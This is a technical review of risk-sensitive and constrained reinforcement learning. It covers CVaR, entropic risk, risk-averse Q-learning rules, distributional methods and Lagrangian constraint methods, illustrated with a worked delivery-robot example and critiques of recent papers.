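*Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes a trade-off between static measures, which are easy to interpret, and nested measures, which are consistent but usually hard to interpret. A static CVaR of 60 means that the worst 1% of trips average 60 points. A nested CVaR can't be read this way, and *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) points out that its value generally depends on how often the measure is applied.

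Suppose C is 50 and a program applies CVaR over the worst 1% once, at the end of the short route. The route is worth 75, so the robot takes it. Now suppose that, in the same yard, the program applies CVaR first to whether someone steps into the robot's path, which happens on 1 trip in 100, and then to whether the brakes act too late, which happens in 1 of 10 such encounters. Each application treats the bad result as certain, so the short route is worth −60 and the robot goes round.

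This compounding can make an agent extremely cautious. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, a nested agent with a risk level of 10% accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 5 that is several unlikely steps away. Even at the second decision point, the chance of that loss is only 1 in 1,000.

Chow and Pavone consider time consistency essential to rational decisions. Two later results weaken that argument. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows how to construct nested measures that make a given policy consistent, as long as no other policy is uniformly better. Consistency alone therefore does little to narrow the choice of policy. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also notes that whether a policy counts as consistent depends on how one sets up the later decisions.

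A robot can also keep to a plan more reliably than a person, so precommitment is practical. But as in the breakdown example, precommitment is harder to justify to the people in the yard, who face the full risk once the robot reaches the blockage.

### Why the entropic measure works step by step

The entropic measure avoids the conflict between static and nested risk when there is no discounting. The exponential of a sum is a product, so for a known reward r followed by a random return G,

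E[exp(−β(r + G))] = exp(−βr) · E[exp(−βG)]

Points that the robot has already earned multiply the score of every remaining option by the same factor. They can't change the ranking, so the robot doesn't need to remember them. This gives an equation much like Bellman's:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (1/β) log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(−β max Q(s′, a′))

Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced this approach for Markov decision processes in 1972. In the blocked-route example with β = 0.01, turning back is the better choice whether the robot evaluates it at the depot or at the blockage. The long route is worth about 69 from the depot, so the robot sets out and keeps to its plan.

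*Distributional Deep Hedging* cites a theorem that only the entropic family is time-consistent among measures that meet three conditions. The measure must depend only on the distribution of returns, adding a guaranteed 5 points to the return must raise its value by 5, and its value must reflect every possible loss. Chow and Pavone cite a related result that only the expected return and the worst case are time-consistent among coherent measures, a class that includes CVaR. The entropic measure isn't coherent because it depends on the units of reward.

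The main difficulty is choosing β, which has no everyday meaning. Marthe and colleagues propose calculating the best policy for every β, which is feasible because the best policy changes at only a finite number of β values. With C at 1,000, the delivery robot's best policy is the short route when β is below about 0.004 and the long route above that. Designers can then choose among these policies using a measure they understand, such as CVaR.

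Marthe and colleagues also use the entropic value at risk, EVaR, which is the highest value over all β of

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] + (1/β) log α

EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same α, so it is a cautious substitute. It can be well below CVaR, though, particularly when returns have heavy tails.

### Why the dual decomposition of CVaR fails

Static CVaR is easier to explain to a regulator, so researchers have looked for an efficient way to optimise it. One correct method uses the formula

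CVaR_α[X] = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − X, 0)] }

For a fixed z, the expression in braces is the expected utility of the total return. A program can maximise it by including the points earned so far in the state, though this makes the state space much larger. It can then search for the best z.

An alternative dual formula defines CVaR as the lowest average obtainable by changing the outcomes' probabilities, where no new probability may exceed 1/α times the original. For a fixed policy, one can split this calculation into steps. Each step changes the probabilities of the possible next states and passes on a new risk level between 0 and 1. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed finding the best policy in the same way, by choosing the best action for each state and risk level. Many later papers built on this method.

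Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that dynamic programming for CVaR can fail however finely it divides up the risk levels. In their counterexample, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and the goal is to maximise the average return over the worst half of runs (the CVaR). State 2 always gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise.

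| Action in state 1 | Possible returns over all runs | CVaR, worst 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Take the gamble | −50 (20%), 10 (50%), 100 (30%) | −14 |
| Take the certain 0 | 0 (50%), 10 (50%) | 0 |

The best achievable CVaR is 0, but the method reports 4. Let w be the new weight on state 1, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The certain 0 gives 10 − 10w, and the gamble gives the larger of 10 − 60w and 90w − 50. The method should hold each action fixed and find its lowest value over all w, which is that action's CVaR. Instead, it picks the better action separately for each w and then takes the lowest value, which is 4 at w = 0.6. An agent in state 1 has to choose one action, and that choice can't depend on w, which exists only in the calculation.

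Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure in terms of risk levels. In this example, the level passed to state 1 equals w, and the method's policy takes the certain 0 when that level is below 0.6 and gambles when it is above. If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of runs all pass through state 1, so the correct level there is 1, but at level 1 the policy gambles. If the agent gambles, the correct level is 0.4, but at that level the policy takes the certain 0. Therefore, no risk level is consistent with the policy's choice.

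The reported CVaR provably differs from the true CVaR exactly when no consistent set of risk levels exists. It is never lower than the true value, so any error makes a policy look safer than it is. The reported value is correct for policies that don't depend on the risk level.

Godbout and Durand also show that no improved algorithm could make one such policy optimal for every starting risk level. In a version of the example with a third action, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to level 0.5 in state 1, but each needs a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each starting risk level.

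### How discounting changes risk aversion

Discounting can make a cautious agent less cautious over time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) proves this for a class of objectives based on smooth utilities, including the entropic measure. As discounting shrinks the remaining rewards, the utility curve becomes almost straight over the range still at stake, so the agent becomes almost risk-neutral.

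Suppose the delivery robot works a long shift, with β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 per minute. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting within each trip. After t minutes, the robot chooses as if β were 0.01 × 0.99ᵗ. It prefers the long route when the penalty exceeds about 440 at the start, 1,090 after 100 minutes and 12,700 after 500 minutes. With a penalty C of 1,000, it goes round the yard early in the shift and crosses it later, even though the yard is equally dangerous throughout.

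Designers can avoid this by applying the entropic measure separately at each step, as in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025):

r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂ + …))

This keeps β the same throughout the shift, but the result is no longer the entropic measure of the total discounted return. With discounting, then, even the entropic family cannot have both properties.

The form of discounting matters too. Moghimi and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to choose one of six targets at different distances. Two rewards in a cell are equally likely. They compare exponential discounting at 0.8 per step with hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward's weight falls quickly at first and more slowly later.

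| Objective | Choice with exponential discounting | Choice with hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
| Entropic, β = 0.5 | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
| Entropic, β = 1.5 | 20 for certain, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and both risk-averse agents choose more distant ones. So a designer needs to know the risk measure to predict how a discount function will affect behaviour.

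### Differences outside the tail

CVaR does not reward an improvement that leaves the worst runs unchanged. Suppose a new route returns 70 on 1 trip in 100 and 85 on the rest. It is never worse than the long route and usually better, but both have a CVaR of 70 over the worst 1%. Adding a small multiple of the expected return to the objective makes the new route score higher.

The same indifference can develop during a run. In the formula with z, only returns below z affect the score. Once the robot has earned so much that nothing left in the shift could bring its total below z, every remaining action scores the same, even one that causes a collision. Moghimi and colleagues note that this can eventually happen with CVaR in long discounted problems. CVaR then gives no guidance, whereas the smooth utilities become risk-neutral.

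Giving bad outcomes more weight can also stall learning. *Return Capping* (2025) explains that common methods for maximising CVaR discard all runs except the worst fraction. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a maze in which up to 90% of runs reached neither the target nor a guard and had the same low return. A learner that used only the worst 5% of all runs would find no difference in return between them and would discard the runs that reached the target.

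## Versions of Q-learning for risk-sensitive objectives

Ordinary Q-learning estimates an average because it moves each estimate by a fixed fraction of the error, and these moves average to zero when the estimate equals the mean. Estimating a worst case, a CVaR or an entropic value from individual samples requires a different update rule. In the rules that follow, x is the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), δ is the error x − Q(s, a), and η is the step size, because α already denotes the worst fraction of runs.

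### Keeping the worst return

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a counterpart of Q-learning for the worst-case objective. García and Fernández write its update as

Q̂(s, a) ← min{ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) }

The update uses no step size or averaging. Table entries can only decrease, so they have to start at or above the true values. If every possible outcome keeps occurring, each entry falls to the worst return that chance can produce when the agent acts as well as it can afterwards.

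If each of the delivery robot's trips counts as a single step, the short route's entry is 90 until the first collision, then drops to −10 − C and stays there. A robot that always picks the highest entry has one collision, after 1,000 crossings on average, and never enters the yard again, even if C is 0. If each trip instead counts as ten one-minute steps, the low value moves back by one step on each later crossing, so the robot makes nine more crossings before it stops using the route.

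In an ordinary learner with a constant step size, the effect of a collision eventually fades, but in this one it is permanent. This is also a weakness, because if a faulty sensor reports one crash on the long route, the robot avoids that route forever, even after someone replaces the sensor.

García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested the rule in 2003 on a grid with a cliff and random slips. He found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. His compromise replaces the value of the best next action in the target with a weighted average of the values of the best and worst next actions. With equal weights, the agent was about as pessimistic as before, but it sometimes reached the goal. The compromise guards against bad later actions but not against bad luck. In the yard, the robot can only carry on, so its best and worst next actions are the same and the compromise gives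 the same values as ordinary Q-learning.

Heger also proposed ignoring returns whose total probability is below a chosen level. At a level of 1%, this would ignore the robot's collisions. With neural networks, convergence to the optimal values is no longer guaranteed, so designers need to know how much the errors can reduce performance. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) analyses this problem.

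### Giving bad surprises more weight

Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier published a less extreme rule in 2002. It changes the size of each update according to the sign of the surprise:

- If δ is positive, Q ← Q + η(1 − k)δ.
- If δ is negative, Q ← Q + η(1 + k)δ.

The number k lies between −1 and 1. At 0 the rule is ordinary Q-learning, and near 1 it approaches the worst case.

Suppose the short route's entry is 70, C is 9,900, η is 0.1 and k is 0.5. A safe crossing returns 90, a surprise of 20, so the entry rises to 71, compared with 72 under ordinary Q-learning. A collision returns −9,910, a surprise of −9,980, so the entry falls to −1,427, compared with −928 under ordinary Q-learning.

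Over many trips, the entry settles where the weighted surprises cancel:

0.999(1 − k)(90 − Q) = 0.001(1 + k)(Q + 10 + C)

This is the ordinary average with the odds of a collision multiplied by (1 + k)/(1 − k), which gives the following thresholds for the robot:

| k | Odds of a collision multiplied by | Penalty C above which the long route wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 19,900 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6,580 |
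| 0.9 | 19 | About 970 |
| 0.99 | 199 | About 20 |

If the estimates are stored in a table and the usual conditions on step sizes and exploration hold, they converge with probability 1 to values that satisfy this kind of balance in every state. Unlike the entropic measure's β, k doesn't depend on the units of reward, because multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies every surprise by 100, which leaves the balance unchanged.

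The rule also makes a collision affect the learner's choices for longer. With C at 1,000 and η at 0.1, an ordinary learner whose estimate was 90 before a collision prefers the yard again after 17 safe crossings. A learner with k at 0.9 takes 234. But a larger weight has no effect on a collision that hasn't happened yet, so a learner whose early crossings are all safe still prefers the yard.

The rule applies the extra weight at every step, so the caution compounds, as it does with a nested risk measure. Suppose the robot's state records when someone steps into its path, which splits the 1 in 1,000 risk into a 1 in 100 chance followed by a 1 in 10 chance. At k = 0.5, the threshold then falls from 6,580 to 2,620, even though the yard is no more dangerous. García and Fernández raise a related objection that the altered values no longer reflect an action's true long-term worth and can make the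 policy too pessimistic.

### Exponential weights

Exponential utility was popular in control theory long before it had a practical Q-learning rule. According to García and Fernández, Borkar derived a version for finite problems in 2001 and 2002. Basu and colleagues extended it in 2008, with a convergence proof and a version for continuous states. One way to write an entropic update is

Q ← Q + (η/β)[1 − exp(−βδ)]

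The estimate settles at the entropic value, where exp(−βδ) averages 1. Small values of δ have nearly the same effect as in ordinary Q-learning, but large negative values have a much larger effect.

With β = 0.01, η = 0.1, C = 1,000 and a current estimate of 70, a safe crossing adds 1.8 points to the estimate, while a collision subtracts about 490,000. This puts the new estimate far below −1,010, the lowest return a trip can have. With C = 9,900, the exponential is too large for the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use.

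A program can instead store the average of exp(−βG), where G is the return, and take the logarithm only when it compares actions. This average is much steadier, and a 10% error in it changes the entropic value by only about 10 points. But in the robot's case nearly all of the average comes from collisions, so estimating it to even 10% accuracy takes about 100,000 crossings, as many as it takes to measure the collision rate.

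The entropic risk measure can be computed step by step only when rewards are not discounted, so total-reward problems, which have no discount and no fixed end, are a natural setting for it. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Hau and colleagues, 2025) describes risk-averse versions of these problems as a promising framework.

### Learning the distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates several quantiles of the return for each action instead of one average. The 5% quantile, for example, is the return that 5% of runs fall below. For a quantile estimate θ at level τ, a simple update is

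θ ← θ + η(τ − 1) if the target is below θ, and θ ← θ + ητ otherwise

At τ = 5%, the quantile estimate falls by 0.95η when a target is below it and rises by 0.05η when a target is above it. These changes balance when 5% of targets are below the estimate. Each target is the reward plus a discounted quantile from the next state. For a fixed policy, the estimates settle on an approximation of the return's distribution. A program can then average the lowest quantiles to estimate each action's CVaR and choose the action with the highest estimate.

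#### Too few quantiles

A common choice is N evenly spaced quantile levels, the lowest of which is 0.5/N. With 32 quantiles, the lowest level is about 1.6%. The robot collides on only 0.1% of crossings, so all 32 estimates for the short route settle at 90. Their average is also 90, so even a risk-neutral choice based on it doesn't account for collisions. The program needs more than 500 quantiles for any of them to represent a collision, and with 1,000 exactly one does.

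That quantile can also take a long time to learn, because the size of each update doesn't depend on the size of the loss. With C at 19,900 and a step size of 1 point, the estimate falls by about 1 point after each collision and rises by about half a point over the safe trips in between. It has to fall 20,000 points, which takes about 40 million crossings. A step size of 1,000 points reduces this to 40,000 crossings but makes the middle quantiles jump by 500 points on every trip.

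#### Why the best CVaR at each step isn't the best CVaR overall

Even with perfect quantiles, choosing the action with the highest CVaR in each state doesn't maximise the CVaR of the whole run. In the blocked-route example, the learner evaluates a blockage by the worst 1% of what can follow, although the trips that get there already make up the worst 1% of all runs. It therefore chooses to turn back, and the distribution it uses at the depot includes only that response to a blockage. This excludes the plan to cut through, which is best from the depot, so the robot parks.

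The method doesn't optimise nested CVaR either. In the earlier two-stage example with C at 50, the nested value of the short route was −60. A distributional learner passes on the full distribution, so it finds the static value, 75, and crosses the yard. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that policies learned this way are in general optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

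#### A robot with a CVaR penalty

Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, combined 32 quantiles with a separate risk penalty, which was added to the network's training loss whenever the CVaR of recorded safety violations exceeded a limit. A simulated car had to reach as many goals as possible in 1,000 steps among ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. The researchers tested each version on 100 runs.

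| Method | Goals reached | Average violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles only | 239 | 0.05 |
| Penalty on average violations | 329 | 0.06 |
| Penalty on CVaR of violations | 448 | 0.05 |

Enwerem and colleagues claim fewer collisions in their abstract, but the violation cost didn't fall. The car reached almost twice as many goals at the same violation cost, which would be an improvement if the penalty caused it, but that is doubtful. In the loss as they write it, the penalty depends on costs stored in the replay buffer and not on the network's weights, so it is a constant at each training step and can't steer the network towards safer actions. The results for the worst 10% and the worst 5% were also identical. Their convergence claim assumes convex losses, but a neural network's training loss isn't convex.

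### Adding a budget to the state

In the threshold formula for static CVaR, a learner with a fixed threshold z only needs to minimise the average shortfall below z. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that it can do so with one extra number in the state, the budget b. The budget starts at −z and changes with every reward:

b′ = (b + r)/γ

Without discounting, the budget b is the points earned so far minus the threshold. If b is negative at the end of the run, its absolute value is the shortfall.

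#### Why the rewards were sparse

In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the reward is 0 at every step until the end, when the learner receives the shortfall as a negative reward. A robot that loses half its budget early in a long shift gets no signal about the loss until the shift is over.

If the run never ends, that signal never arrives. Muni and colleagues prove that a table of zeros is then the only bounded solution to the Bellman equation, so a program that starts with zeros never learns anything. The equation has the right solution among certain unbounded functions, but there is no obvious way to keep a neural network within that set.

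#### Redistributing the shortfall

Muni and colleagues replace the zero reward with the change in shortfall at each step:

r̃ = min(0, b + r) − min(0, b)

Suppose the delivery robot has a threshold of 70, so that its budget starts at −70, and C is 500. On the short route, the three kinds of reward are:

| Event | Original reward | Bäuerle and Ott | Redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the first nine minutes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
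| Delivery in the last minute | 99 | 0 | 79 |
| Collision in the last minute | −501 | −580 | −501 |
| Total for a safe trip | 90 | 0 | 70 |
| Total for a collision | −510 | −580 | −510 |

The last two columns always differ by 70 in total, so they rank policies identically. The 20 points that a safe short trip earns above the threshold no longer count, while the loss from a collision counts in full. The short route averages 69.42 redistributed points and the long route 70, so the robot takes the long route round the yard.

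This is potential-based shaping with min(0, b) as the potential. It gives the learner its information earlier and keeps the correct values within r_max/(1 − γ) of zero, where r_max is the largest absolute reward. The new Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any bounded starting table.

#### Q-learning with budgets

The budget can take any value, so the program divides its range into a grid. The next budget depends only on the current one and the observed reward, so one real step can update the entries for every budget on the grid. The table is much larger, but the robot doesn't need to repeat its trips for each budget.

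Muni and colleagues prove that this method converges with probability 1 to the solution for the chosen grid, provided that the step sizes meet the usual conditions and the learner tries every action in every original state infinitely often. One round of training covers every α, because the program chooses the starting budget for a given α after training.

The grid introduces an error in CVaR of at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α), where Δ is the grid spacing. If no reward is positive and the program rounds budgets down, the calculated CVaR is never higher than the CVaR its policy achieves. The dual method's errors, by contrast, always make a policy look safer than it is.

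The bound is weak for small tails, though. In the experiments, γ was 0.9 and the spacing was about 0.044, so at α = 1% the bound is about 40 points, while possible returns range from −100 to 0. Very large penalties also widen the spacing between budgets. With C at 9 million, 5,000 evenly spaced budgets would be about 1,800 points apart, far too coarse to register a delivery.

#### The crater grid

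Muni and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 4 rows and 5 columns. A robot lost 1 point for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and a quarter of its moves went in an unintended direction. They trained the robot for 75,000 episodes in each of 10 runs, then tested the policy for each risk level on 10,000 trips.

As α fell from 100% to 1%, the worst returns improved and the robot entered fewer craters. When α was small, the robot's policy had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy. The Q-learning results closely matched those of a calculation that used the true probabilities, except when α was between 50% and 60%, where the best policy switches to a longer route.

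The crater result is evidence about failures as well as returns, but the crater count was discounted, so later falls counted for less. A crater entered after ten steps counted 35% as much as one entered immediately, so a robot could improve its score partly by falling in later. The only comparison was with the risk-neutral policy, so it doesn't show whether a robot learns faster with the new reward than with Bäuerle and Ott's. Muni and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

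#### Other methods with convergence results

Muni and colleagues also describe a 2026 method by Kim and Min, *Predictive CVaR Q-learning*, which learns one function for the tail's value and another for its probability. It works only for runs of limited length. Hau, Delage and three co-authors published a convergence analysis of Q-learning for quantile objectives in 2025. A quantile objective is the same as value at risk, so at the 1% level it would still miss the robot's collisions.

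### Training CVaR Q-learning on a fixed number of samples

Convergence theorems apply when the number of samples can grow without limit. Wu, Lei and Huang (2026), in *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning*, study how to train with a fixed number of samples. Their objective is nested CVaR, so their results don't extend to the CVaR of a whole run.

They start from an algorithm that Huang and Haskell published in 2021 with a convergence proof. It has two loops. The inner loop estimates a threshold y for each state and action, which should be the return at the edge of the worst fraction α. The outer loop updates the Q-value with a target that, for rewards, is

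y − max(y − x, 0)/α

Small errors in the threshold y can badly distort the target. Suppose the robot uses the worst 1% of outcomes and the right threshold for the short route is 90, so that a safe crossing gives a target of 90. If y is 91, the target drops by 99 points to 91 − 100 = −9, but if y is 89, it drops by only 1 point to 89. The threshold also keeps moving during training because it depends on Q-values that are still changing.

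#### Six changes to the training

Wu and colleagues kept the same objective and added six changes to the training one at a time. They tested each version on daily Bitcoin trading, with 27 market states, six possible positions, 20 random seeds and 856,000 samples per run. The residual in the table is the average gap, on the training data, between a Q-value and the value the Bellman equation gives for it.

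| Change added | Average residual |
|---|---|
| None | 1.220 |
| Shrink threshold steps according to each entry's own visits | 3.530 |
| Shrink them further as the Q-value steps shrink | 0.612 |
| Pull thresholds towards observed results in the first 5% of training | 0.608 |
| Sample all actions evenly for 60% of training, then favour the best | 0.237 |
| Average more of the recent targets as training goes on | 0.225 |
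| Set the step sizes and the length of the inner loop from the data | 0.185 |

Used alone, the first change made results worse because it left the threshold steps too large late in training. The early pull barely changed the average, but at the two smallest step scales that Wu and colleagues tested, every run diverged without it and none diverged with it. The complete method also had smaller residuals than the version before it at every tail level tested, from the worst 50% to the worst 10%, but it has no convergence proof of its own.

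#### Results on later data

Wu and colleagues then tested the policies on 918 later days, after trading costs:

| Policy | Total return | Largest fall from a peak | Daily CVaR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six changes | 23.6% | 6.5% | 0.41% |
| No changes | 19.2% | 17.8% | 0.50% |
| Always hold 20% in Bitcoin | 11.3% | 12.6% | 0.42% |
| Buy and hold | 35.4% | 52.2% | 2.10% |

The trained policy earned a better return than a constant 20% holding, with smaller falls in value. The two had almost equal daily CVaR loss, the measure closest to the policy's objective. Most of the reduction in tail loss compared with buying and holding therefore seems to come from taking small positions, which doesn't require learning.

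The task also leaves out much of what makes safety difficult. In this model, a trade doesn't affect the next market state, so no action can lead to a later disaster. A "failed" run in the paper means that training diverged, not that harm occurred.

### How much data the tail needs

An estimate of CVaR over the worst 1% uses only about one run in a hundred. If returns vary smoothly, 10,000 runs tell us roughly as much about CVaR as 100 runs tell us about an ordinary average. CVaR is harder to estimate when it depends on rare collisions. In 10,000 crossings with C at 9,900, the robot has about ten collisions, give or take three. This makes the estimate of its average return uncertain by about 3 points around a true value of 80, and the estimate of CVaR uncertain by about 320 points around −910.

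Choosing between routes can take less data than measuring their CVaR. In the example with a threshold of 70, no gain on safe trips offsets a collision, so about 4,000 crossings, with four expected collisions, are enough to separate the routes by two standard errors for any value of C. The risk-neutral learner needed 35,000 crossings with C at 30,000. But a learner that has had no collision would estimate the short route's CVaR at 90, choose a threshold of 90 and cross the yard. After 500 crossings, six learners in ten would do this.

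Replaying the same data doesn't add new examples of the worst outcomes. Wu and colleagues got their 856,000 samples by passing 400 times through 2,140 pairs of consecutive days, an average of 79 pairs per market state. The worst tenth of those 79 is about eight pairs, and the worst 1% is less than one. A simulator that produces accidents more often can help if the program weights them correctly.

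Nested objectives are harder to learn when runs are long. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* proves an upper bound on regret, the performance lost while learning, for one kind of risk-averse Q-learning. The bound grows as H²N^H√K over K runs of H steps, where N is the size of the mini-batches that define the risk measure. With N = 2, the factor N^H is about 1,000 for a 10-step run and about 1 billion for a 30-step run. Actual learning may be much faster than this bound implies.

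Distributional methods have been applied outside small grids. Muni and colleagues cite one for camera-based robotic grasping (2020) and one for four-legged walking (2024), but they count both among the methods that Lim and Malik's result covers. García and Fernández wrote in 2015 that an earlier distributional method using CVaR had proved effective only in a problem with 14 states.

Evidence about rare failures is harder to get than evidence about returns. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails on fewer than 1 run in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 test runs without a failure. Enwerem and colleagues' 100 test runs could not have established a failure rate below 3%, even if none had failed. The crater grid had enough test runs, but its robot goes astray on a quarter of its moves, so the results give little evidence about accidents that happen once in 1,000 trips.

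## Limits on unsafe outcomes instead of penalties

Designers can leave collisions out of the reward altogether and state how often they may happen. The problem is then a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, in which one or more extra signals, called costs, each have their own limit. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, write the goal in a form that, for a single cost, amounts to

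maximise J(π) subject to K(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, K(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit.

### A cap on the robot's collisions

Suppose the delivery robot's designers set the collision penalty C to zero, give each collision a cost of 1, and allow one collision in 10,000 trips. The short route earns 89.9 points on average but has ten times the allowed rate of collisions. The long route earns 70 and has none. The best policy takes the short route on a randomly chosen 10% of trips, which uses up the allowance and earns 0.1 × 89.9 + 0.9 × 70 = 71.99 points.

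If the designers required a policy without randomness, the best they could get would be the long route's 70. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) cites a result by Eugene Feinberg and Adam Shwartz for problems with a single limit. If runs start in a fixed state and rewards and costs have the same discount factor, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions. The robot's policy randomises at the depot.

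When a problem is small and its probabilities are known, linear programming can find the best policy. For the robot, the unknowns are the shares of trips on which it takes the short route (s), takes the long route (l) or stays parked (p). The program maximises 89.9s + 70l subject to s + l + p = 1 and 0.001s ≤ 0.0001. In larger problems, the unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state.

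### The Lagrange multiplier

Learning algorithms usually turn the limit into a price per unit of cost, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and adjust the price during training. The combined objective, called the Lagrangian, is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(K(π) − d)

A typical algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Act with the current policy for a batch of runs.
2. Measure the average cost per run.
3. Raise λ if the measured cost exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise, but never below zero: λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d)), where η is a step size.
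4. Improve the policy using the reward minus λ times the cost, then return to step 1.

For the robot, the Lagrangian is 89.9 − 0.0009λ for the short route and 70 + 0.0001λ for the long route. The two are equal at λ = 19,900, the threshold penalty from the original example, where both are 71.99. Every mixture of the two routes also has a value of 71.99 at that penalty, so no fixed penalty singles out the 10% policy.

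Adjusting λ solves this problem only on average. Suppose the program measures the collision rate exactly, η is 1 million, and the robot switches at once to whichever route scores higher, preferring the long route in a tie. Starting from zero, λ rises by 900 a round while the robot takes the short route on every trip. After 23 rounds λ reaches 20,700, and the robot switches to the long route. λ then falls by 100 a round until it drops below 19,900, when the robot takes the short route across the yard for one round and the cycle repeats. From then on, the robot crosses the yard in one round out of ten, the most the limit allows. But no round uses the 10% policy, so a designer who stops training and keeps the latest version gets a robot that either always crosses the yard or never does.

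The policy also exceeds the limit while λ is still rising. If each round has 1,000 trips, the robot has about 23 collisions before it first leaves the yard. Measured collision rates are noisy too. About 37% of 1,000-trip rounds on the short route have no collisions, and after each of these the program lowers λ even though the policy's collision rate is ten times the limit.

Zhang and colleagues note that two earlier multiplier methods could not guarantee that policies would stay within the limit during training. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, keeps each new policy close to the previous one and has an approximate bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit. The bound divides its error term by (1 − γ)², which multiplies the term by 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so the bound can be very loose.

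### Learning the probability of harm separately

Geibel and Wysotzki separate harm from reward for a different reason. They argue that in a chemical plant, the return corresponds to the yield, and it seems inappropriate for the same number to reflect an explosion that could kill people. A large penalty would usually prevent an explosion, but nobody would know how likely one still was.

They call the dangerous states error states and define risk as the probability of ending in one. A signal that is 1 when a run ends in an error state and 0 otherwise has an expected undiscounted sum equal to that probability. The program can therefore learn it just as it learns an ordinary value. It keeps two tables, Q for reward and Q̄ for risk, and chooses the action with the highest

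ξQ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)

where ξ is the weight on reward. Training starts with ξ at 0, so the program first looks for the least risky policy. This also shows whether any policy can meet the limit. The program then raises ξ step by step until the risk in some state of interest passes the limit.

If reward and risk have the same discount factor, a fixed ξ is equivalent to a penalty of 1/ξ for entering an error state. For the delivery robot, ξ = 0 leads to the long route rather than parking, because the rule breaks ties in favour of reward. The robot switches to the short route once ξ passes about 0.00005, which corresponds to a penalty just below 19,900. The risk is then 1 in 1,000, above the limit, so the search stops and the designers keep the long route. The method misses the last 1.99 points because it searches only policies without randomness, which its designers preferred for efficiency and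 predictability.

They tested it on a grid of 36 squares, 11 of them error states along two edges. One goal was next to the error states and the other was in a safer corner. Moves went astray 21% of the time, and the limit was a 13% risk from every square that wasn't an error state. The least risky policy met the limit everywhere, with an average value of 0.442. The policy that maximised reward had a value of 0.46 but exceeded the limit from two squares. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64 with an intermediate policy that met the limit everywhere.

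A risk measure based on returns would not have helped much in this grid. Every policy has the same worst-case return, and a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no more variance in its returns than one that heads for the goals.

Starting with the least risky policy reverses the usual order, in which λ starts at zero and the early policies ignore cost. Accidents still happen during learning because the program can estimate Q̄ only by entering error states, so the method seems best suited to a simulator. It also has no general guarantee of convergence with neural networks.

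### What an average limit allows

On a single trip the robot has either one collision or none, so its average cost is also its probability of a collision. Average cost and probability differ when costs add up over a run. Suppose each second the robot spends within a metre of someone adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is an average of 25 per shift. A robot that spends no time that close to anyone on nine shifts and 250 seconds on the tenth meets the limit.

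Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, object that such limits spread the danger of one moment over a whole run, although a car can collide in a single time step. Many CMDP definitions also discount the cost, which weakens the limit further because a late collision then counts little toward it.

Designers can limit other features of the cost instead. In the example, the probability of exceeding 25 is 10%, the average cost over the worst 5% of shifts (the CVaR) is 250, and the average excess above 25, counting shifts below 25 as zero, is 22.5. A limit on any of these could rule the robot out. A limit on the probability alone doesn't restrict how far the cost goes above 25.

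#### A remaining budget in the state

As with the CVaR of returns, a policy can control what happens on each run only if its state includes its remaining budget. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) adds this to the state and limits the average excess, E[max(K − b, 0)], where K is now the cost of a single run and b is the budget. The program learns the distribution of future returns and costs rather than only their averages, and adjusts a multiplier for each starting budget. Because training uses randomly chosen budgets between 0 and 30, the designers can set the budget afterwards without retraining.

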